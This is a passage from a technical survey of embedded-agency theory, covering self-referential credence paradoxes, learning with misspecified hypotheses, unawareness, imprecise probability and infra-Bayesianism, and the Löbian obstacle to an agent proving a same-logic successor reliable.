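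An agent could instead give up knowledge of its own credences. Suppose its credence in $L$ is 0.4. It can still be coherent if it gives credence 0.4 to "my credence in $L$ is below 1/2", although it is then wrong about itself. Many philosophers hold that rationality rules out such ignorance. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, disagrees. She follows Frank Ramsey in treating a belief as a disposition to act, which its owner may not know about. For example, people who sincerely deny any racial bias may still choose between equally good job applications by the applicants' names. Roush argues that even gross mistakes about one's own beliefs need not lead to sure loss. $L$ is an exception, because the agent loses whatever it believes about its credence in $L$. Her conclusion suits an embedded agent, which has to learn about its own dispositions from evidence, as it does about other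 things.

The agent could also give up having a single credence in $L$. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that it should suspend judgement about $L$, and represents this attitude by a range of credences. The paradox then returns as a problem about suspending judgement itself. Bowen answers that it can be indeterminate which attitude the agent has.

### Axioms for a probability that applies to itself

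Economists and computer scientists often keep self-reference out of the agent's language by treating "the probability of ... is at least 1/2" as an operator, like "not", instead of a property that sentences have. Campbell-Moore objects that such languages can't easily generalise about sentences. For example, they can't express "Annie is certain that Billy is uncertain about something". A language that can make such generalisations and contains arithmetic also contains sentences like $L$.

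Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, looked for basic laws of type-free probability, which applies to statements about itself. Their system RKf contains the usual laws for combining probabilities and a rule that if the system proves $\varphi$, it may conclude that $\varphi$ has probability 1. It does not assume that whatever has probability 1 is true. Combined with the rule, that assumption would lead to the liar paradox.

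RKf is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if we add even a simple principle of self-knowledge, such as the axiom that if $\varphi$ has probability 1, then "$\varphi$ has probability 1" also has probability 1. Let $\lambda$ be a sentence equivalent to "$\lambda$ does not have probability 1".

1. The system proves that if $\lambda$ has probability 1, then $\lambda$ is false. By the rule, this whole conditional has probability 1.
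2. Suppose that $\lambda$ has probability 1. By the new axiom, "$\lambda$ has probability 1" has probability 1 too. It follows from the conditional that "$\lambda$ is false" has probability 1, which is impossible.
3. So $\lambda$ does not have probability 1. But this is what $\lambda$ states, so the system has proved $\lambda$.
4. By the rule, $\lambda$ has probability 1, which contradicts step 3.

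Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the proof applies the rule to something derived from the new axiom. The proof therefore shows that the system can't take as an axiom that an agent recognises all its own certainties, but it doesn't rule out an agent that does. The system can include the converse principle, that whatever is certainly certain is certain, without contradiction.

Gödel's theorem also has a counterpart here. RKf gives probability 1 to each statement it proves, one at a time. But no consistent extension of RKf can prove the general claim that everything it proves has probability 1.

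RKf assumes that the agent gives probability 1 to exactly the true statements of ordinary arithmetic, so no program could compute the agent's probabilities. A stronger system, RKσ, adds the limit condition that Mercier and colleagues considered for the probability that some number has a property. RKσ is consistent but ω-inconsistent, which means that for some property, it proves that a number with the property exists, but also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction.

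Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from much weaker assumptions, starting with the principle that a rational agent gives no credence to a statement of the form "$A$, and the rational credence in $A$ is 0". Let $M$ be the sentence "the rational credence in $M$ is 0". Then "$M$, and the rational credence in $M$ is 0" amounts to "$M$ and $M$", which is just $M$. So the rational credence in $M$ is 0, which makes $M$ true. We have now proved $M$, so the rational credence in it can't be 0. Some logicians respond to the liar paradox by rejecting proof by contradiction, but this argument doesn't use it. Schechter lists five ways out, including a Tarskian hierarchy of credences and denying that $M$ has a rational credence at all, and finds that each gives up something highly plausible.

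### Ranges instead of numbers

Campbell-Moore's semantics extends Kripke's construction to probability. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/3 to each of three possible situations, and the construction has so far made a sentence true in one, false in another and neither in the third. "The probability of this sentence is at least 0.3" is then true, because the probability is already at least 1/3. "At least 0.7" is false, because the probability can reach only 2/3. "At least 0.5" stays undecided until the sentence is made true or false in the third situation. Ordinary sentences end up with exact probabilities. If the construction starts with no verdicts, $L$ never gets one, and the semantics places its probability only somewhere between 0 and 1.

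This lets Campbell-Moore restate the principle of self-knowledge: if it is *true* that the probability of $\varphi$ is at least $r$, then the agent is certain of it. No claim that would fix the probability of $L$ is ever true, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

The drawback is that "the liar sentence is true or it isn't" doesn't get probability 1 either. The agent also needs a way to act on ranges. It could judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range, like the repaired causal decision theorist who declines both boxes, but it would then risk being exploited by Elga and Gustafsson's money pump.

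### Knowing your credences only approximately

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept exact, coherent probabilities and weakened self-knowledge slightly. In a 2013 draft they proved that an agent can satisfy the following principle for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{if } a<P(\varphi)<b,\ \text{ then } P\bigl(a<P(\varphi)<b\bigr)=1.$$

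The agent can therefore be certain of its credence to any number of decimal places, but it needn't be certain of the exact value. Its credence in $L$ must be exactly 1/2. If it were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of $L$. If it were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that $L$ was false. At exactly 1/2, the agent can't use the principle to conclude that its credence is not below 1/2, because every interval around 1/2 includes numbers below 1/2.

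This solution violates the condition that RKσ adds. The agent gives probability 1/2 to $L$, and so to "my credence in $L$ is below 1/2". If its credence is below 1/2, it must be below by at least $1/n$ for some whole number $n$. But for each particular $n$, the agent is certain that its credence differs from 1/2 by less than $1/n$. So it gives probability 1/2 to the claim that some such $n$ exists, but probability 0 to the claim for each particular $n$. Campbell-Moore reports a more extreme failure in the same construction, in which the agent is certain that some number has a property but gives probability 0 to any of the first $n$ numbers having it, however large $n$ is.

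Logical inductors do something similar with computable credences, which they set like market prices. Suppose that, for each $n$, the $n$th sentence is true exactly when the agent's credence in it on day $n$ is below $p$. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this credence converges to $p$ as $n$ grows. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying sentences repeatedly priced well below $p$, which would be true, or selling those repeatedly priced well above $p$, which would be false. Traders must respond continuously to prices, so they can't exploit the sentences' switch from true to false at $p$.

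Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80%. If you become confident in the claim, you have reason to lower your credence towards 0, and if you come to doubt it, you have reason to raise your credence. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a credence above or below it.

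The agent also learns about its other credences. If its credence in the $n$th sentence of an efficiently generated list lies inside some interval, at least a small margin from either endpoint, the agent becomes nearly certain that the credence lies in that interval. The required margin can shrink to zero over time.

### Beliefs that act on the world

$L$ is an extreme case of a common situation in which believing something changes how likely it is. In another case, which Campbell-Moore adapts from Jennifer Carr, a yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at least 1/2. Credences of 0 and 1 are both perfectly accurate. Evidence can't favor one over the other, but if you want to do the handstand, you have a practical reason to be confident.

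Epistemic decision theory treats adopting a credence as a choice, with accuracy as the payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes it as a way to justify norms such as probabilism. In 2013 Greaves asked what it recommends when credences affect the facts.

In the most troubling case, Emily can plainly see a child in front of her, and ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If $x$ is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with probability $1-x/2$. If she believes her eyes, $x=1$ and each comes out with probability 1/2. Her best credence about each is then also 1/2, so her total inaccuracy is $10\times0.25=2.5$. If she is instead certain that no child is in front of her, all ten are sure to come out, and she can predict this perfectly. Her only error is about the child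 she can see, so her total inaccuracy is 1.

By this measure Emily should deny what she sees, which few people would call rational. Greaves considered epistemic versions of evidential and causal decision theory and found that a variant of the causal version handled most cases well, but none of the versions gave the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's.

So accuracy is a doubtful aim for an agent whose beliefs affect the world, if the agent gets credit for making the world easier to predict. That incentive disappears if we judge credences against what the agent currently takes the facts to be. By that standard Emily believes what she sees, although Alice still has no stable credence. A belief's effects can still be reasons for wanting to have the belief, as the money is a reason for wanting to intend to drink Kavka's toxin, but they aren't evidence that the belief is true.

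### Beliefs about another player's beliefs

Two agents' beliefs about each other can create a similar paradox. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler published an example in 2006: Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. An agent's assumption is their strongest belief, the one that implies all their others.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is correct, so she should believe he is right. If she doesn't, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so she should believe he is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction. Brandenburger and Keisler concluded that a model whose language can express such statements can't contain every assumption that the language can describe.

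*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada, 2026) gives a precise version. A situation $w$ has property $D$ if, in every situation that Ann considers possible in $w$, Bob considers $w$ impossible. Suppose that in $w$ Ann believes that Bob assumes $D$, meaning that in every situation she considers possible, the situations Bob considers possible are exactly those with $D$.

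- If $w$ has $D$, then Bob considers $w$ possible in all those situations, but $D$ requires that he doesn't.
- If $w$ lacks $D$, then Bob considers $w$ possible in at least one of them. But he considers only situations with $D$ possible, so $w$ must have $D$.

So Ann can't have this belief if she considers at least one situation possible. The same argument works for a chain of any number of players.

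Yamada compares the paradox with G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences like "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can know it. An agent can believe it without contradiction if the agent doesn't always recognise its own beliefs. Ann's belief about Bob is impossible even then, so giving up introspection doesn't help her as it helps with $L$. Yamada therefore counts the paradox as a case of Moore's puzzle only in a generalised sense, and traces it to the kind of self-reference in Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. The contradiction disappears if Ann thinks that Bob merely believes $D$ instead of assuming it, because Bob can then consider $w$ impossible even if $w$ has $D$.

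## How can an agent learn when the truth is not among its hypotheses?

An agent can have coherent beliefs about itself and other agents while all its hypotheses about the world are false. Embedded agents should expect their hypotheses to be false because they are smaller than their worlds, and Bayesian updating can't add a hypothesis that is missing.

### Small worlds and large ones

Savage knew about this limit. He meant his theory for what he called a small world, where an agent can work out in advance how it would respond to anything it might learn. Using the theory elsewhere, he wrote, would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that most economists have ignored this restriction.

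On Binmore's reading, Savage's agent starts with gut feelings about what it would believe after each possible course of events. These usually conflict, so the agent revises them until they are consistent. The resulting prior summarises opinions the agent has already settled on, and Bayes' rule only recovers them. In a large world the agent can't finish these revisions. When something happens that it never considered, it may reasonably reverse its view of which of two events is more likely. Savage's axioms give it no reason to apply Bayes' rule instead.

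Binmore also points out that consistent beliefs can be inaccurate. Physicists use both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict, because each predicts well in its own domain. Bayesians often reply that enough data will lead an agent to the truth, but the theorems they cite require a grain of truth. Binmore does not object to statisticians who choose a prior because similar ones have worked before. An embedded agent can likewise use Bayes' rule as a method that has worked well in the past.

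### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 3/4 and that it has probability 1/4. It starts with credence 1/2 in each. A head is three times as likely under the first hypothesis, and a tail is three times as likely under the second, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{P(3/4)}{P(1/4)}=(h-t)\ln 3.$$

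Each toss moves the log-odds up or down by $\ln 3$ with equal probability. This random walk strays arbitrarily far from zero but always returns, so the agent's confidence swings between the two hypotheses forever, as Demski and Garrabrant warned it might.

The agent is also usually very confident. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least six, which makes the agent more than 99.8% sure of a false hypothesis. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2017) proves a similar result for an agent that considers two ranges of bias, equally far from 1/2 on either side. In the long run its credence in each range is close to 0 or close to 1, with equal probability. Autzen argues that an agent with two equally bad hypotheses should end up undecided between them.

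The Bayesian guarantee about logarithmic scores still holds here, so the agent's total score never falls more than one bit behind that of either hypothesis. But the guarantee is of little use, because the agent still falls about 0.2 bits per toss behind a forecaster who always gives heads probability 1/2.

A more cautious learner does better. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

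$$q_{n+1}=(1-\gamma_{n+1})\,q_n+\gamma_{n+1}\,B(q_n,x_{n+1}).$$

Here $q_n$ is the agent's credence after $n$ observations, $B$ is the credence Bayes' rule would give after the next observation $x_{n+1}$, and $\gamma$ is a weight that shrinks over time, for example as $1/n$. Suppose the agent has credence 0.8 in the 3/4 hypothesis. Bayes' rule would move it to 0.92 after a head and 0.57 after a tail, which average 0.75, so the credence moves towards 1/2 on average. When the steps are small enough, the random variation cancels out and the agent ends up giving each hypothesis credence 1/2 and correctly forecasting heads with probability 1/2.

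Bervoets and colleagues proved that, with finitely many hypotheses and independent observations, this agent's forecasts approach those of the best mixture of its hypotheses. But caution can be a disadvantage if the agent needs to know which hypothesis is right. In one of their examples, a signal appears with probability 2/3 in the true state, but the agent thinks the probability is 9/10. A Bayesian agent still becomes certain of the true state, while the cautious agent's credence in it approaches only 17/24.

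### Where beliefs concentrate

If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the 3/4 hypothesis would be slightly less wrong than the other, and a Bayesian agent would eventually settle on it. After 10,000 tosses, though, there would still be about a 2% chance that the agent preferred the worse hypothesis.

The general result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much logarithmic score a forecaster loses on average by using a hypothesis $\theta$ instead of the true distribution $p^*$:

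$$D(\theta)=\sum_y p^*(y)\,\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p_\theta(y)}.$$

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions, a Bayesian's credence eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. If several hypotheses tie, credence may keep moving among them, as it does with the fair coin.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that an agent can come to favor one of several hypotheses that fit equally well when the hypotheses form a continuous range. Suppose a worker's career has stalled. She may have no ability, or her circumstances may exactly cancel out the ability she has. Both explanations fit her record equally well, but the second requires two exact coincidences and the first only one. If she is Bayesian and her prior is smooth and rules nothing out, she will come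 to blame a lack of ability.

Berk's theorem guarantees only the best average fit, so an agent might settle on a hypothesis that predicts most of its observations well but is badly wrong about the few that matter to its goals.

### When the agent's acts produce its data

What an agent observes usually depends on what it does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent can come to rest. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player has beliefs that meet two conditions:

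- the player's strategy is optimal given those beliefs;
- the beliefs give weight only to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the data that the players' strategies actually produce.

In their example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 and 20 respectively. The monopolist believes that average sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, $a-b\times\text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. No line in this range matches average sales at both prices.

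| Price charged | A best-fitting line | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | $40-3\times\text{price}$ | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | $37-3.5\times\text{price}$ | 60 | 20 |
| 2 in 35 out of 36 periods | $40-\tfrac{10}{3}\times\text{price}$ | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the monopolist always charges the same price, whether 2 or 10, it infers from the data that the other price would be better. The only equilibrium is to charge 10 once in every 36 periods on average. The monopolist then thinks the two prices are equally good, although one earns more than three times as much as the other.

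Esponda and Pouzo proved that every finite game of the kind they study has such an equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles into one of these equilibria. Behaviour might never settle, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the agent's beliefs then follow whichever hypotheses best fit the mix of acts it has taken so far. Jin found that behaviour can cycle even when one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

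The framework still treats an act as an input to the world and assumes exact Bayesian updating, so an embedded agent doesn't fully meet its conditions. But its warning about data applies to embedded agents too. A designer who tests an agent's model only against data from the agent's current policy can't tell how well the model would do under another policy.

### Possibilities the agent has never thought of

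Sometimes an agent lacks the concept it needs. The economist Oliver Hart had a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. It would be odd to say that he gave this possibility a low credence, or that he knew he didn't know about it.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that the usual models of knowledge cannot represent unawareness. In those models, whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which the statement is true. The paper proposes three requirements for unawareness. First, an agent that is unaware of $E$ doesn't know $E$, and doesn't know that it doesn't know $E$. Second, it is unaware of being unaware of $E$. Third, no agent ever knows that it is unaware of $E$ in particular. Let $U$ be the statement "the agent is unaware of $E$".

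1. Suppose the agent is unaware of $E$. Then it is also unaware of $U$.
2. So it doesn't know that it doesn't know $U$.
3. But no agent ever knows $U$, so "the agent doesn't know $U$" is true in every state.
4. There is therefore a statement that is true in every state but that the agent doesn't know. Standard models rule this out, because their agents know everything that is true in every state.

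The assumption in step 4 is a form of logical omniscience. Dropping it isn't enough if the agent still knows whatever follows from each thing it knows, because an agent that is unaware of even one thing then knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues suggested giving the agent its own, less complete states, in which some statements are neither true nor false. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper used several state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) avoids the impossibility by slightly weakening one axiom. These models help an outsider who knows what the agent is missing, but the agent can't use them to list what it is missing.

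Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that an agent that notices a new possibility should keep the ratios between its old probabilities. Suppose a detective gives credence 0.6 to the butler's guilt and 0.4 to the cook's, then realises that the gardener might have done it. If she gives the gardener 0.1, she should lower the others to 0.54 and 0.36. The rule doesn't tell her how much credence to give the gardener.

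Critics such as the philosopher Anna Mahtani object that the result can depend on how we describe the old possibilities. Suppose the butler and the gardener are men and the cook is a woman. The detective used to treat "the butler did it" and "a man did it" as the same possibility. Once she also suspects the gardener, she can't keep both the ratio of butler to cook and the ratio of man to woman. A new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. If you think a bus and a train are equally likely to arrive first, and then realize there might be roadworks, you should think the train is more likely.

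### Sets of probabilities

Binmore suggests that after a surprise, an agent should keep its old probabilities but give only upper and lower limits for the probabilities of new events. For example, an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg contains 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or white in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing white could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

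In a 1991 book, the statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of imprecise probabilities, in which a set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs. The agent will pay up to the lowest expected value that any function in the set gives a bet, and will sell the bet for no less than the highest. At prices in between, it need not trade.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a rule for choosing in 1989. Under a weakened version of the usual axioms, they proved that an agent acts as if it had a set $C$ of probability functions and chose the act with the best worst case:

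$$\max_a\,\min_{P\in C}\,\mathbb E_P[u(a)].$$

With Ellsberg's urn, such an agent would rather bet on red than on black, because its worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 with red and 0 with black. It would also rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white", because the worst-case chance is 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. Many people share both preferences. No single probability function can produce both, because the first preference requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires black to be more likely than red.

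Binmore doubts that an agent with half-formed impressions would have a well-defined set of priors. He also reports experiments in which people showed little aversion to unknown odds. The main reason seems to be that the experiments reduced the chance that the experimenter could rig the draw.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a related idea from engineering, called robust control. Their agent has one model $P$ that it doesn't fully trust. It imagines an opponent who can replace $P$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but who pays a penalty for moving further away:

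$$\max_a\,\min_Q\,\bigl\{\mathbb E_Q[u(a)]+\theta\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\bigr\}.$$

The penalty uses the same divergence as Berk's theorem, and $\theta$ measures how much the agent trusts its model. For example, the agent might be offered a bet that wins or loses 1 on a coin its model treats as fair. With $\theta=1$, the opponent raises the chance of losing from 50% to 88%, and the agent values the bet at −0.43 instead of 0. This caution protects the agent against moderate errors in its model, but not against events to which $P$ assigns probability zero, because the penalty for giving them any positive probability is infinite.

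### Why updating is difficult

Applying Bayes' rule to each member is the obvious way to update a set of probabilities, but it can make the agent dynamically inconsistent. Suppose the agent holds the bet on "black or white" from Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't white. After updating, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The agent now prefers a bet on red, so it would pay to swap its bet for "red or white", even though it would have paid to prevent that swap before the draw.

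Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the problem disappears if the set contains every combination of the agent's possible credences about what it will learn and its possible credences after learning it. For the urn, this means adding probability functions under which red has a chance as low as 1/9 or as high as 1, so the agent becomes consistent by ignoring its knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red.

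### Infra-Bayesianism

The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of forum posts in 2020. Each hypothesis is a set of probability functions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the world and leave the others open. For example, it might specify every even-numbered digit in a sequence and allow any odd-numbered digits. A Bayesian hypothesis would need a complete forecast of the odd-numbered digits too. An infra-Bayesian agent only needs one of its sets to contain the true environment, and even a very complicated environment can belong to a set with a short description.

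Kosoy and Appel solved the updating problem by keeping information that Bayes' rule discards. For each probability function, the agent remembers how likely the observation was, and how much utility it would have expected if it had observed something else. In the urn example, both bets would have paid 1 on a white ball. After hearing that the ball isn't white, the agent still compares

$$\min_P\,[P(\text{black})+P(\text{white})]=\tfrac23 \quad\text{with}\quad \min_P\,[P(\text{red})+P(\text{white})]=\tfrac13,$$

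so it keeps its original bet. Kosoy and Appel proved that updating in this way is dynamically consistent. As in updateless decision theory, outcomes that the agent knows didn't happen continue to affect its choice.

The worst-case rule can also handle Newcomb's problem. The hypothesis allows both possible forecasts and gives the agent an infinite reward if the forecast is wrong, so the worst case is always a correct forecast. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one.

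The main learning results concern regret, which here means how far the agent's rewards fall short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start which set was correct. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an algorithm and regret bounds for problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a broad class of decision problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). In that broader theory, a hypothesis can recommend a single act in each situation and guarantee a minimum result from it, while predicting nothing about the other acts. The 2025 bounds ignore how much computation the agent needs, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian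 agents with classical ones and finds that the infra-Bayesian agents do better in the worst case.

The guarantees are only as strong as the hypotheses. An agent that knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 1/4 and 3/4 will never become falsely certain of either figure, but it won't pay more than 25 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads. No learner can guarantee low regret if a single early mistake could ruin it permanently. The regret bounds also assume an agent with fixed inputs and outputs. In 2021 Kosoy proposed a version called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the whole universe and the computations running in it, including the agent's own.

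## Can an agent prove that a successor using the same logic is reliable?

An agent whose hypotheses or hardware have become too limited may do best to build a better agent, or to rewrite itself as one. It then needs a reason to expect the new agent to act well. In a 2013 draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that accept only proofs as reasons. Yudkowsky announced the draft in the forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A design "tiles" if it can approve copies of itself generation after generation, as one tile repeats across a floor.

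### The obstacle

Let $T$ be the agent's proof system, and let $S_b$ be the statement that act $b$ is safe. The agent performs $b$ only if it has proved $S_b$ in $T$. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system but finds proofs faster. The agent can't predict what this successor will do, and it would gain little from one whose every act it could predict. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) therefore hold in *Understanding Trust* that a good solution must let an agent trust a successor without predicting its acts.

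Building the successor is also an act, so the agent must first prove that it is safe.

1. From the successor's program, the agent can prove "if the successor does $b$, then $\Box S_b$", where $\Box S_b$ means that $T$ proves $S_b$.
2. It needs to prove "if the successor does $b$, then $S_b$".
3. The missing step is $\Box S_b \to S_b$. The agent doesn't know which acts the successor will consider, so it needs this step for every $b$. This is part of proof reflection for $T$, the statement that whatever $T$ proves is true.
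4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove $\Box S_b \to S_b$ only if it already proves $S_b$. But $T$ may prove that some acts are unsafe, such as switching off a reactor's cooling. If $T$ is consistent, it can't supply the missing step for those acts.

The agent trusts $T$ and acts on its own proofs in it, but it can't act on a report that someone else has found one. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, reduces the problem to a machine with an assistant that only proves theorems. When the assistant reports that it has proved $A$, the machine learns that $A$ is provable, but not that $A$ is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The machine can't fully trust itself either. If it shows that a proof of $A$ exists but the proof is too long to write out, it can't act on $A$.

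The obstacle also affects logics that don't mention arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on logics of knowledge or belief that become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves. For example, one common logic assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction, and this assumption causes the same trouble as a proof system proving its own consistency. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

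### Weaker successors

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let each $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ plus proof reflection for $T_k$. An agent that uses $T_3$ can prove that whatever $T_2$ proves is true, so it can build a successor that uses $T_2$. That successor can build one that uses $T_1$, which can build one that uses $T_0$. The agent that uses $T_0$ can't approve even a successor that also uses $T_0$.

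An agent that starts at $T_{1000}$ gets a thousand generations of successors before the sequence ends, but each can prove less than the one before. This is a problem because an agent usually builds a successor to get something more capable than itself.

### Adding reflection step by step

Logicians have studied the same sequence in the other direction. In 1939 Alan Turing asked how much mathematics someone could prove by starting from a system they trust, adding a statement that the system is reliable, and repeating the step. The process can continue past every finite stage, because the union of all the finite stages is itself a system, $T_\omega$, that can be extended in the same way. Turing proved that if a mechanical check succeeds for every whole number, some stage soon after $T_\omega$ proves that it does. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that with a stronger form of reflection, every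 truth of arithmetic is provable at some stage.

These theorems are less useful than they sound, because they depend on how one describes the infinite stages to the system. Finding the right description can be as hard as finding out whether the original statement is true.

They also solve a different problem, because they justify moving to a stronger theory, while the successor problem requires an agent to trust a successor that uses the same one. A person who trusts $T_0$ has good reason to accept $T_1$, and so on upwards. But an agent that reasons only in $T_1$ can't prove that a successor using $T_1$ is reliable, let alone one using $T_2$. An agent that uses $T_\omega$ can at least prove reflection for any finite stage, and so choose how many generations will follow it. But once it has picked a stage for its successor, each later generation has to use a lower stage than the one before,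 until none are left.

### Systems that prove their own consistency

Gödel's theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic. Starting in the 1990s, Dan Willard constructed weaker systems that are consistent and prove their own consistency. Gödel's argument needs the system to handle the codes of sentences about other sentences, and these codes grow quickly. Willard's systems use operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are no larger than the numbers they start from. Some of the systems can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two numbers have a product. They also prove consistency only for a restricted style of proof that doesn't allow earlier results to be freely reused as lemmas.

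This would seriously handicap an agent. To prove that a program with one loop inside another always finishes, the agent would typically need to know that $n \times n$ exists for every $n$.

Consistency is also not enough for the agent, because a consistent system can prove false statements. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't refute the false statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom leaves the system consistent. A successor with a consistent system might prove that an unsafe act is safe, though it would never also prove that the act is unsafe.

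### Short proofs about short proofs

A real agent eventually stops searching for proofs, so it needs to trust only proofs up to a certain length. Let $\text{Con}_T(n)$ be the statement that no proof in $T$ of at most $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction. If $T$ is consistent, it can prove $\text{Con}_T(n)$ for any particular $n$ by checking every proof up to that length, but the number of proofs grows exponentially with $n$.

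In 1986 Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs, whose length grows only as a fixed power of $n$. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, notes that the result covers both Peano arithmetic and ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. The idea is to define truth for formulas of limited size, then show that the axioms are true and that each rule of proof preserves truth. The same reasoning supports a bounded form of reflection: if $P$ has a proof of at most $n$ symbols, then $P$. An agent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same axioms, provided the successor acts only on proofs of at most $n$ symbols.

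Approving a successor also takes a proof, and the length of that proof restricts how long the successor's own proofs can be. Suppose it takes a proof of $2n$ symbols to cover proofs of up to $n$ symbols. Each successor then has half its predecessor's limit, and after twenty generations the limit is about a millionth of what it was. Faster hardware doesn't help, because the predecessor approved only acts backed by proofs within the limit, and building the next successor is one of those acts. The limit stays the same only if covering $n$ symbols takes a proof of no more than $n$ symbols. Pudlák also proved that the length must grow at least as fast as $n$ raised to some power less than 1, which doesn't rule this out. A shrinking limit may be acceptable for an agent that expects only a few generations of successors.

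### Consistency as a scheme

The usual sentence that expresses consistency is a single claim about all numbers: no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, replaces it with a scheme, which is an endless list of statements that 0 doesn't code such a proof, 1 doesn't, 2 doesn't, and so on. To prove the whole list, Artemov uses a selector proof. This consists of a program $s$ and a proof in Peano arithmetic that $s$ always works:

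$$\forall x\,[\,s(x)\text{ is a proof of "}x\text{ does not code a proof of }0=1\text{"}\,].$$

Given a proof $d$, the program finds the most complex formula in $d$ and chooses a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity. It then writes out an argument that every line of $d$ is true in this sense. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, $d$ doesn't end with it. More complex proofs need a different definition of truth, and by Tarski's theorem no single definition covers them all. The arguments therefore can't be combined within arithmetic into a proof of the usual consistency sentence, so the program's existence doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem.

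Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that the scheme is what the mathematician David Hilbert meant by consistency when he called for consistency proofs in the 1920s. On this view, the usual sentence is too strong because it also has to rule out "nonstandard" codes that don't correspond to any real proof. Some models of Peano arithmetic contain these extra numbers, and the theory can't distinguish them from ordinary ones. Artemov concludes that there is no logical barrier to AI that verifies itself.

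Other logicians were unimpressed by an earlier version. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought results of this kind had long been known. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, examined the claim that arithmetic proves, for every number, that the number provably doesn't code a contradiction. Heck called this a very weak notion of consistency, and Artemov replied that he had rejected it too.

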